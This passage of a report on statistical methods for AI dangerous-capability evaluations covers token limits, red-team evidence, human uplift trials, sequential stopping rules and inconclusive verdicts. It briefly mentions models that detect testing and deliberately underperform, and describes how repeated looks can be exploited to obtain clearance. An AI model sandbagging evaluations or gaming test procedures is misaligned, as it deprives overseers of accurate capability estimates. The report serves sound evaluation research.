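| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

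The small gains on the two software benchmarks may partly reflect token limits that were already high. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the models barely improved with more than 600 times as many tokens. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction, and need to raise the limit on their own test until the score stops rising. A gain of 12 points would take the model in the running example from 44% to 56%.

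Such a check can be cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10. At that price, rerunning all 100 tasks would cost about $1,000, although long runs take more time. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

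Irregular suggests choosing the token limit at which the cost per successful attempt is lowest. This avoids waste, but it may be the wrong limit for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a wealthy attacker might pay more for a success. The limit should match what plausible attackers could spend. The definition of the threshold should also include the limit, since a 50% success rate at 2 million tokens indicates a different level of capability than the same rate at 50 million.

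Elicitation depends on the software around the model as well as on computation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost between different setups on the same tasks. As *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate doesn't show how many more tasks the model would solve with further engineering effort. Reading the records of failed attempts can help evaluators decide whether to make that effort. If the model often ran out of tokens or misused a tool, improving the setup is probably more useful than adding new tasks.

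### The hardest tasks are the easiest to cut

New tasks also differ in what they cost to run. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from data on AI agents that the cost of running a task roughly doubles with each doubling of the time a person would need to do it. An eight-hour task would therefore cost about eight times as much to run as a one-hour task. If a test has equal numbers of tasks at each doubling of length, the longest tasks account for about half the total cost. Evaluators whose budget is halved can stay within it by dropping only those tasks, but they are the ones that best distinguish a very capable model.

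Bova simulated the consequences for models released every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming the length of task they could complete doubled about every seven months. The full test ranged from tasks a model would solve 90% of the time to tasks it would solve 10% of the time. When money was short, the simulated evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first. A model reached the threshold if it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 days.

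The effect of a tight budget depended on how the evaluators turned task outcomes into a verdict. When they added up success rates weighted by difficulty, they detected the crossing late or not at all, because the missing tasks contributed nothing to the total. Fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating success to task length, let them infer performance on the missing tasks from easier ones, so they detected the crossing on time even with large cuts.

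The simulation gives curve fitting an advantage, because the simulated models' success rates follow a logistic curve. A real model might do better or worse on very long tasks than its results on short ones would predict. Fitting a curve is an easy way to limit the error caused by a small budget, but evaluators should keep at least a few of the hardest tasks to check the fit. In the running example, where the score is a simple percentage, dropping hard tasks would have the opposite effect and make the model look more capable than it is.

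An earlier model shows how quickly gaps at the top can matter. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, placed dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Tests detect the dangers a model has reached at some rate per unit of the scale, and the evaluators go by the highest danger they detect. By the time a model reaches 10, the chance that they have missed the crossing is

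e^(−total detection rate between 5 and 10).

At a rate of 0.5 per unit, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If testing thins out above level 6 and the rate there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%.

In this model, tests below the threshold don't help detect a crossing, however many are run. Extra testing just above the threshold can make up for gaps further up. Quadrupling the testing rate between 5 and 6 would bring the chance of a miss back down to about 9%. The model can't be used to determine how much testing is worth its cost, because its numbers are illustrative and it has no false alarms.

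### What a clean red-team result can establish

Some tests are meant to find rare failures rather than measure a success rate. In red-teaming, for example, testers act as attackers and try to make the model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much an evaluator's beliefs should change when the testers find none.

The calculation compares a dangerous model, which produces harmful output at a rate of h₁ per prompt, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate of h₀. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is dangerous shrink by a factor of

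((1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀))ⁿ.

The evaluators need those odds to fall to 1 to R, a probability of 1/(1 + R), before they deploy the model. If R is 9, the starting odds are even, and the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate, they need the following numbers of clean, independent prompts.

| Dangerous harm rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 440 |
| 0.1% | about 4,400 |
| 0.01% | about 44,000 |

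The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough for the first row but not the others. The number of prompts needed depends on what counts as acceptable. If the safe model never produced harmful output, about 220 prompts would be enough for the first row.

A better procedure can replace thousands of prompts. Suppose a skilled team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then changes the odds by a factor of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is what R = 9 requires. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the evaluators would need six failed campaigns. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates, so a team that can break into almost any model provides little evidence about a particular one.

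Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. To estimate the first, evaluators must try the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that developers rarely report the result. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because testers base each attempt on the results of the previous one. If the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, the formula overstates how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

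### Studies with people

Human studies address a different source of shared error, the gap between what a model can do in a test and what people can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models of the time.

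In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Evaluators who relied only on the computer-based result might have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues observed.

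The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but its chance error is large. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI models could have done anything from cutting the rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit, with a success rate about 1.4 times as high on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

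*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that such studies should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 500 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The proposal also allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the two error rates are equal. This improves on the usual practice of tolerating a higher rate of missed effects than false alarms, but it still doesn't make the more harmful error less likely than the other.

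In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a human study to check an alarming result from a simpler measure. By that measure, an AI model gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The human study compared attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The comparison confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the criteria in advance and keeping preliminary warning signs separate from confirmed findings.

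A human study may take too long for an urgent verdict. In the running example, eight weeks of delay at $5 million a day would cost $280 million, while even perfect information is worth only about $80 million. Evaluators could instead run the study on an earlier model and use it to calibrate a cheaper test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests deriving benchmarks from large laboratory studies in this way. Calibration reduces the shared error for every later model given the cheaper test, which spreads the study's cost over many verdicts, provided that newer models don't help people in ways the earlier study couldn't reveal. Other evaluators, such as OpenAI in its two-stage testing, use slower tests to follow up cheap ones.

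## Rules for when to stop testing

In the batch calculations, the evaluators choose the number of tasks before they see any new results. They could instead check the score as results come in and stop once the verdict is clear enough. This usually saves runs, but it changes how often the verdict is wrong, and anyone who prefers one verdict could get it by stopping when the score favors it.

### Working backwards from the last run

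After each run, the evaluators can clear the model, treat it as crossed, or pay for another run. The first two options have expected losses of R × p and 1 − p. The third has an expected loss equal to the cost of the run, c, plus the average loss they will face afterwards, assuming that they choose well from then on. If J(p) is the smallest expected loss available at probability p, then

J(p) = min(R × p, 1 − p, c + average of J(p′)),

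where p′ is the probability of a crossing after the next run.

The evaluators can't solve this equation directly, because J appears on both sides. But if there is a last possible run, they can work backward from it, a method called *backward induction*. After that run only the two verdicts remain, so J is the smaller of R × p and 1 − p. They use that to work out what the last run is worth, which gives them J one run earlier, and repeat this until they reach the present.

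Suppose the developer in the running example will wait at most two more days. Each day allows 50 new tasks and costs $5 million, or 0.05 units. The evaluators begin with the second day and calculate, for each possible result of the first day, whether 50 more tasks would reduce the expected loss by more than 0.05 units. The bell-curve approximation gives this plan.

| Successes in the first 50 new tasks | Combined score on 150 tasks | Best action |
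|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 42.0% or less | Stop and clear |
| 20 to 27 | 42.7% to 47.3% | Run the second day |
| 28 or more | 48.0% or more | Stop and treat as crossed |

The evaluators would need the second day about 58% of the time, so they would run 79 new tasks on average. The plan has a net value of 0.40 units, compared with 0.38 for committing to both days in advance. The best fixed batch, 150 tasks, is also worth 0.40 units but always takes three days.

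A rule that checks after each run only whether one more would be worthwhile on its own can stop a test far too early. If the model had solved 46 of the first 100 tasks, no single result could change the verdict, so one more task would be worth nothing, but 100 more would be worth 0.28 units. The equation avoids this mistake because the value of a run includes the chance to continue after it.

The saving also depends on results arriving one after another. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, that testing in stages can take longer overall. If the evaluators had enough computers to run all 100 tasks in one day, splitting them over two days would save some computation but add a day's delay, which costs far more in the running example.

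In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) described the best solution for a very general version of this problem. They gave explicit solutions for the case that matters here, with two possible actions, random sampling and a constant cost per observation. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* credits them with using backward induction before the mathematician Richard Bellman developed it into a general method.

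The lecture covers a case with only two possible explanations of the data and no limit on the number of runs. The best rule is to continue testing while the probability of one explanation lies between two fixed cutoffs. With a loss of 25 for either error and 1.25 for each observation, the cutoffs are about 26% and 79%. Doubling the loss per observation makes the decision-maker stop sooner and err more often. If one observation adds at least as much loss as the maximum expected loss, the decision-maker should never take it. That limit is 0.9 units in the running example.

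Cutoffs are harder to set for a threshold test, because the true success rate could be anything. They move as results accumulate, since each new task shifts the combined score by less than the one before. The evaluators can still calculate them, but they need a computer and a table that lists the cutoffs for each number of tasks.

### Wald's sequential test

A simpler rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, starts from two acceptable error rates. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, economists working in a US government statistics group, encountered the stopping problem during the Second World War. Abraham Wald solved it and set out the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

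The test compares two success rates. Suppose evaluators want to tell a model that succeeds on 40% of tasks, which is safely below the threshold, from one that succeeds on 50%, which has reached it. They accept a 10% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 40% and a 5% chance of a missed crossing if it is 50%. After each task they update the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results so far are for a 50% model than for a 40% model. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

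Write α for the false-alarm rate and β for the rate of missed crossings. The evaluators stop at one of two boundaries:

clear if the ratio ≤ A = β/(1 − α) = 0.056,

treat as crossed if the ratio ≥ B = (1 − β)/α = 9.5.

After n tasks, the evaluators clear the model if it has at most 0.45n − 7.1 successes and treat the threshold as crossed if it has at least 0.45n + 5.6. After 100 tasks, they would clear a model with 37 or fewer successes and treat the threshold as crossed for one with 51 or more. The model with 44 successes is between these boundaries, so they continue testing.

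Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives Wald's approximation for the average length of the test. At a true rate of 40% it is

(α × ln B + (1 − α) × ln A)/(average change in the log of the ratio per task).

Dividing the numerator, −2.38, by the average change, −0.0201, gives 118 tasks. The next table gives the results of the same reasoning for other true rates. A fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 210 tasks whatever the true rate is.

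| True success rate | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48 |
| 40% | 118 |
| 45% | 160 |
| 50% | 98 |
| 60% | 37 |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, among tests with error rates at least as low, when the true rate is either of the two it compares. If those are 40% and 50%, the proof doesn't cover the rates between them.

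The test runs longest at 45% because the results there favour neither explanation. At 40%, each task lowers the log of the ratio by about 0.02 on average, and at 50% each task raises it by about as much. At 45%, the average change is almost zero, so the ratio reaches a boundary only by chance. By the same approximations, about a quarter of tests at 45% run past 210 tasks, and about 6% run past 400. If both error rates were tightened to 0.1%, even the average test at 45% would be longer than a fixed test, at about 1,170 tasks compared with 940.

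Ling and colleagues report that telling apart two language models with similar scores may take almost the whole benchmark. Wald's sequential test has no maximum length, so evaluators need to set one and decide before they start what verdict to give if the test reaches it.

Another version of the test has a built-in cap. Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes how Gary Lorden combined two one-sided tests to shorten the worst case. In the running example, one test would check for evidence that the model's true rate is above 40% and the other for evidence that it is below 50%, each by comparison with a third rate such as 45%. The first test to find enough evidence determines the result. The two boundaries slope towards each other and, with cautious settings for the same error rates, meet at about 520 tasks, where testing has to end. A capped test with the same error rates as the uncapped one needs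 somewhat more tasks on average when the true rate is 40% or 50%.

### What the two error rates assume

Evaluators who choose a 10% false-alarm rate and a 5% missed-crossing rate have implied a loss ratio of about 2, probably without noticing. Each stopping boundary should be where the expected loss from stopping has fallen to about the cost of further testing. If the two success rates are equally likely beforehand and both errors are rare, this makes the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the missed-crossing rate roughly equal to the loss ratio, R. For R = 9, a 10% false-alarm rate should be paired with a missed-crossing rate of about 1.1%. The average test length would then rise to about 185 tasks if the true success rate is 40%, 247 if it is 45% and 109 if it is 50%.

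The choice of 40% as the lower rate also matters because the test doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms for models between 40% and 50%, even though they are below the threshold. A 45% model would trigger a false alarm about 56% of the time, close to the 61% under the 6.4-point guard band with 100 tasks. Moving from a fixed test to a sequential one therefore does little to reduce false alarms for such models.

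A stopping rule's stated error rates do not hold when the same error affects every result. If clumsy prompting lowers every result by five percentage points, a model with a true rate of 50% performs in the test like a 45% model. The evaluators would clear it 44% of the time instead of 5%, and they could hardly detect the problem from the length of the test.

### Sequential testing of AI agents

Software developers have a similar problem when they check whether a change has made an AI agent less reliable. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to this problem. In one worked example, an agent should pass 90% of the time, and the developers want to detect a drop to 80%. They allow a 5% chance of rejecting a sound agent and a 10% chance of passing one that has got worse.

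The example gives an average of 52 runs if the agent is sound and 34 if it has got worse. Those numbers don't follow from the formulas printed beside them. The boundaries, on a log scale, are −2.25 and 2.89. The average change per run is −0.0367 for a sound agent and 0.0444 for a worse one. Wald's approximations then give

(0.95 × −2.25 + 0.05 × 2.89)/−0.0367 ≈ 54 runs

for a sound agent and

(0.10 × −2.25 + 0.90 × 2.89)/0.0444 ≈ 54 runs

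for a worse one. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 101 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half of them in both cases. The example claims savings of 52% and 69%.

Bhardwaj also ran the test on real agents, using four language models, on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for the fixed test. But the agents passed every time, so there was no drop in the pass rate for either test to detect. The sequential test reaches a passing verdict fastest when every run passes, and in the 90% against 80% example, 20 passes in a row are enough.

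The experiment therefore shows how soon the test stops in the easiest case, but not how often it would catch an agent that had got worse. Bhardwaj reports that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation. For a threshold verdict, the comparable result would be a model that fails every hacking task, a case in which evaluators have little need for a stopping rule.

### Stopping when the score is precise

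In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that uses a different kind of stopping rule. It ends a test when the estimated score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability given the prior and the results. By default, it stops when this range is less than 5 points wide. It applies a similar rule to each task, so it can stop repeating tasks on which the model is consistent while it continues with others.

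If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, optstop can also stop the test. A test that meets neither condition runs to its full planned length, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely, because a run of failures can make a low score look precise. Optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the actual width must be under 1 point, rather than 5, before the test can stop. With a flat prior, a model with no successes would meet the 5-point limit after about 70 tasks and the 1-point limit after about 350. A model with a true success rate of 1% has an even chance of failing 70 tasks in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 350.

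Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with three levels of performance. Nearly every setting had 200 tasks with ten runs of each. The models completed all the planned runs while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened test with the full one.

| Type of score | Runs saved, range | Runs saved, average |
|---|---|---|
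| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 73% |
| Ordered grades | 57–92% | 75% |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% |

The shortened tests differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. The savings were smaller in the pass-or-fail settings, which are the relevant ones for the hacking example, because each run gives less information. The savings also depend on how many runs are planned. Ten runs of each task leave many repeats to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from tests with fewer planned runs. The lowest score was about 5%, so none of the nine settings triggered the extra caution that applies below 1%. Pilditch checked that safeguard separately.

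An estimate can agree with the full test and still be inaccurate. In a simulation with known true rates, optstop's model for pass-or-fail scores produced 94% intervals that contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be almost 50% wider to contain it 94% of the time. An evaluator who used the uncorrected intervals to set a guard band would make it too narrow.

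### Why precision is the wrong target near a threshold

A precision rule stops testing once the interval around the score is narrow enough, however far the score is from the threshold. If tasks are independent and run once each, a 97% interval less than 5 points wide requires a standard error below 1.15 points. A model that scores around 20% would need about 1,200 tasks to reach that. But after 100 tasks, its score is already more than seven standard errors below a 50% threshold, so the other 1,100 would add almost no information about which side of the threshold it is on.

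The rule can also stop too early when a model is near the threshold. If the model's score is 48.5%, the rule stops after about 1,900 tasks with an interval of 46% to 51%. The probability of a crossing is then about 10%, where the expected loss is at its highest, 0.9 units, or $90 million in the worked estimate. Whether more testing is worthwhile depends on its cost, which the rule also does not take into account. At $5 million a day, one more day of 50 tasks would be modestly worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected loss by about $9 million. If the runs were cheap and the release date were months away, the evaluators should run many more.

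This is a mismatch of purpose more than a fault in optstop. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop once an estimate is precise from rules that stop once the evidence favours one of two conclusions, and recommends the first kind for describing how well a model performs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, 2026) also lists precision and the crossing of a threshold as separate reasons to stop. It found that accepting an error of 2.5 points either way would save 80% of the cost of evaluation on a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text. That trade-off suits someone who wants a rough score, but it doesn't show how many runs are needed to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

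Evaluators could use optstop to describe a model's abilities and a separate rule to reach the verdict. Either way, they should put the tasks in random order, because stopping early will overstate the model's ability if the easy tasks come first and understate it if the hard ones do. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, can shuffle tasks but doesn't by default.

### How repeated looks inflate error

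A guard band calculated for a single look fails if the evaluators look more than once. The band for R = 9 gives a model exactly at the threshold a 10% chance of clearance at any one look. Suppose the evaluators compare the score with the band after 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, using the correct standard error each time, and clear the model as soon as it passes.

| Looks so far | Chance that they have cleared the model |
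|---|---|
| 1 (100 tasks) | 10% |
| 2 (200 tasks) | 15% |
| 3 (400 tasks) | 20% |
| 4 (800 tasks) | 24% |

Each time the evaluators check the results, they have another chance to clear the model by luck. If they kept checking forever, they would be certain to clear it eventually. Similarly, researchers who apply an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of data have about a 19% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

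A developer who wants a model cleared can exploit this by calling the evidence insufficient and asking for more tasks until the score falls below the limit, then declaring the test complete. Every reported score would be correct, but the developer would never have stopped at an unfavourable one. A critic who wanted the model restricted could likewise keep testing until the score rose above the limit.

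### Plans and intervals that allow for repeated looks

One remedy is to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance and apply a stricter standard at each one. Arviv and colleagues use a method that Stuart Pocock introduced for clinical trials in 1977. The method uses the same multiple of the standard error at every look, set high enough to keep the chance of an error over the whole test at the intended level.

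For two looks, after 100 and 200 tasks, that multiple is 1.53 instead of 1.28. This makes the guard band modestly wider, at 7.6 points for the first look and 5.4 for the second, compared with 6.4 and 4.5 for a single look after the same number of tasks. The guarantee covers only the planned looks, so it no longer holds if a developer asks for a third after two disappointing results.

*Confidence sequences* are more flexible. An ordinary 90% confidence interval contains the true value 90% of the time at one planned sample size. A 90% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and there is at least a 90% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluators can therefore look after every task and stop whenever they like, for any reason. One standard version for a success rate extends either side of the score by

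√((n + v) × ln((n + v)/(v × a²)))/(2n),

where n is the number of tasks, a is the acceptable chance that the sequence ever misses the truth, and v is a positive number chosen before the test that determines the sample sizes at which the intervals are narrowest. With a = 10% and v = 50, the evaluators would need the following margins to clear a model.

| Tasks | Guard band for a single look (points) | Margin from the confidence sequence (points) |
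|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 14.6 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Allowing evaluators to stop at any time makes the margin slightly more than twice as wide, so keeping the original margin takes roughly five times as many tasks. That is a lot of extra testing if the evaluators can be trusted to follow a plan, but it may be worthwhile when the party running the test has an interest in the result and outsiders can't check when it looked at the data.

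Many confidence sequences use an idea from Wald's test. If a model's true success rate is 50%, there is at most a 5% chance that the data will ever be 20 times more probable under a 40% rate than under the true one. This ratio is an example of what statisticians now call an *e-process*. An e-process starts at 1, and if the hypothesis under test is true, its average stays at or below 1 whatever rule the evaluators use to stop, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The evaluators can run an e-process for every possible success rate and discard each rate whose process reaches 10. The remaining rates form the interval.

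*CELEUS* (2026) applies this to language models and shows that evaluators can recover some of the lost efficiency. Its method uses an easily obtained prediction of each result to concentrate the real tests on tasks where the prediction is least certain, then corrects for this uneven selection. It reached a given precision with 54–62% fewer tests than the alternatives, and its guarantee held at every stopping time.

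That guarantee applies to the score on a fixed pool of tasks. Extending it to all tasks of the same kind adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool, so testing more of the pool doesn't reduce it. For a pool of 1,000 tasks and a 2.5% allowance for error, this margin is 4.7 points on each side. If the threshold is on the success rate over all tasks, evaluators therefore still need a large pool, even if they run only a fraction of it.

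Close cases remain hard to decide under all of these methods. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model's rate of false answers to a question is within a limit. Questions with rates far over the limit need few samples, while those with rates near it need many and may still be undecided when the sampling budget runs out.

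### What Bayesian updating protects against

Evaluators might hope to avoid the problem altogether by using posterior probabilities. The posterior depends only on the prior and the results, so 44 successes in 100 tasks give the same 11.5% probability of a crossing whether the evaluators planned to stop at 100 or decided to stop during testing. Pilditch cites this *stopping rule principle* as a key reason for building optstop on Bayesian methods.

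The principle does offer protection if the prior matches the models that come up for testing. In that case, about one in ten of the models with a 10% posterior probability of having crossed the threshold will have crossed it, however the evaluators chose when to stop. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives a formal version of this result for comparing two hypotheses, on the condition that the prior does not depend on the stopping time. Some standard default priors violate this condition. The prior that optstop uses for individual tasks also violates it because it adapts to the results, although Pilditch notes that its influence fades quickly and that the prior for the overall score is fixed.

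The protection holds on average over the prior, but not for every possible true success rate. A model exactly at the threshold still has a 24% chance of clearance after four looks under the flat-prior rule. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) used a simulation with a common default prior to compare stated odds with actual frequencies for particular true values. The two disagreed somewhat when the sample size was fixed in advance and much more when stopping depended on the results. If developers tend to submit models close to the threshold, a flat prior describes those models badly, and repeated looks make the mismatch more harmful.

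Stopping can be a mistake even when the posterior is correct. Suppose a developer wants the model in the running example cleared and stops testing as soon as the model fails the 101st task, which is enough to make clearing the better verdict. The posterior probability is accurate, but the developer has gained the clearance by stopping when more evidence was most valuable. The expected loss is still about 0.89 units, and another 100 tasks would reduce it by about half a unit while adding 0.1 units for the testing itself. Under backward induction, the evaluators would therefore continue.

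Bayesian updating also assumes that the evaluators count every run. If a developer discards an unfavourable batch as a faulty setup, or tries several prompts and reports only the one with the lowest score, the posterior is wrong. A plan written before the test and a complete log of the runs make both kinds of manipulation easier to detect. The plan should state when the evaluators will look at the results, which scores will end the test, and the largest number of tasks they will run.

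## Allowing an inconclusive verdict

A test can reach its planned end with a score that gives little support to either verdict. The evaluators could still pick the verdict with the smaller expected loss. They could also report an *inconclusive verdict*, which neither clears the model nor treats it as over the threshold, and gather more evidence before deciding. They need a rule for when to defer and a plan for what happens next.

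### Two ways to define the third outcome

Under the *interval method*, the verdict is inconclusive when the confidence interval contains the threshold. With a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval extends 9.8 points on either side of the score, so a model that solves 41 to 59 of the 100 tasks gets an inconclusive verdict. The method is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to quantify the losses.

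Under the *cost method*, the verdict is inconclusive when deferring has a lower expected loss than either clearing the model or treating it as crossed. The idea comes from pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts items such as handwritten letters into classes and can decline to classify a doubtful one. Chow worked out when it should decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for a wrong answer that costs 1 and a rejection that costs c, where c is less than one half. If the item belongs to the first of two classes with probability p, choosing the likelier class has an expected loss of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The machine should therefore reject the item when

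c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to errors with unequal losses, which a threshold verdict has. Let d be the expected loss from deferring, in units of one false alarm. Deferring is better than clearing the model when d is less than R × p, and better than treating it as crossed when d is less than 1 − p. The evaluators should therefore defer when

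d/R < p < 1 − d.

With R = 1, this is Chow's original rule.

Suppose deferring costs d = 0.4 units, which is $40 million in the worked estimate, and a decisive test settles the question after an eight-day delay. With R = 9, deferring has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is between 0.4/9, or about 4.4%, and 60%. The model that solved 44 tasks has an 11.5% probability of having crossed, so the evaluators should defer, which reduces the expected loss from 0.88 units to 0.4. As d rises, the range for deferral narrows, and it vanishes when d reaches R/(1 + R), or 0.9 units, because one of the two verdicts is then always at least as good as deferring.

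### Where the two methods disagree

The table applies both methods to the first 100 tasks, with the standard error held at 5 points.

| Successes | Probability of crossing | Interval method | Cost method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 2.3% or less | Cleared | Cleared |
| 41 | 3.6% | Inconclusive | Cleared |
| 42 to 51 | 5% to 58% | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 52 to 59 | 66% to 96% | Inconclusive | Crossed |
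| 60 or more | 98% or more | Crossed | Crossed |

The methods give different verdicts mostly for scores above the threshold. A model that solves 59 tasks has almost certainly crossed, and treating it as crossed has an expected loss of 0.04 units, less than a tenth of the loss from deferring. The interval method still gives an inconclusive verdict. A model with a true success rate of 55% would get an inconclusive verdict 83% of the time under the interval method and 23% under the cost method, which would usually treat it as crossed.

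This happens because the interval method implicitly assumes particular losses. Deferring whenever the probability of a crossing is between 2.5% and 97.5% is the cost method's rule for R = 1 and d = 0.025. Evaluators who use a 95% interval are therefore acting as if the two errors were equally bad and deferring cost $2.5 million, or half a day's delay.

The interval method can also be too lenient. If R were 99, the cost method would clear only models that solved 36 tasks or fewer. The interval method would still clear a model that solved 40, even though the expected loss from clearing it would be 2.25 units, more than five times the cost of deferring.

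A lopsided interval rule comes closer to the cost method. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) used one for eight of its twenty tests of a small text-classification model. A test passes only if the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but it fails if the score itself is on the wrong side. In the running example, 41 to 49 successes would be inconclusive. The implied losses are R = 20 and d = 0.5, which are at least plausible for a dangerous capability.

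### What deferring really costs

The fixed loss of 0.4 units for deferring is a simplification, because the loss that remains after the next test depends on the score. If that test consists of 100 new tasks and adds 0.1 units of loss in total, its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds 0.1 units only for models that solved 41 to 48 of the first 100 tasks. For a model that solved 51, the fixed loss of 0.4 makes deferring seem worthwhile, but the new tasks would seldom change the verdict.

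The loss from deferring can also depend on which possibility is true. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a robot controlled by a language model can carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask a question first. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, and refusing a clear one has a loss of 4. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when it is at least about 95% sure that the instruction is clear, refuse when it is less than 40% sure, and ask otherwise.

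On household instructions, this rule had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, including telling the language model the losses and letting it choose. The robot carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In unfamiliar settings, the rule did significantly better in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly worse. Derner chose the losses to express a preference and scored every method by them, which favours a rule designed to minimize them.

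The cost method also needs trustworthy probabilities. When Derner estimated them from a vote among ten sampled answers, the vote was often unanimous. For two of the six model configurations, the robot never carried out a clear instruction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. In a capability test, the most likely source of wrong probabilities is shared error. A shared error of 5 points would widen the range for deferral from 42–51 successes to 38–51, so evaluators who ignored it would clear some models they should test further.

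### Three-outcome rules in recent use

Like the sequential test in AgentAssay, several recent evaluations allow an inconclusive verdict, and most define it with an interval. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) uses 142 questions to test whether AI models know the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein decided that models would fail if the leading model's whole 95% interval lay below a threshold and pass if it lay above. If the interval contained the threshold, the verdict would be that the test needed more questions.

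The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 scored questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes the 95% threshold, so the verdict stayed undecided. Epstein estimates that if the model kept the same score, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below the threshold.

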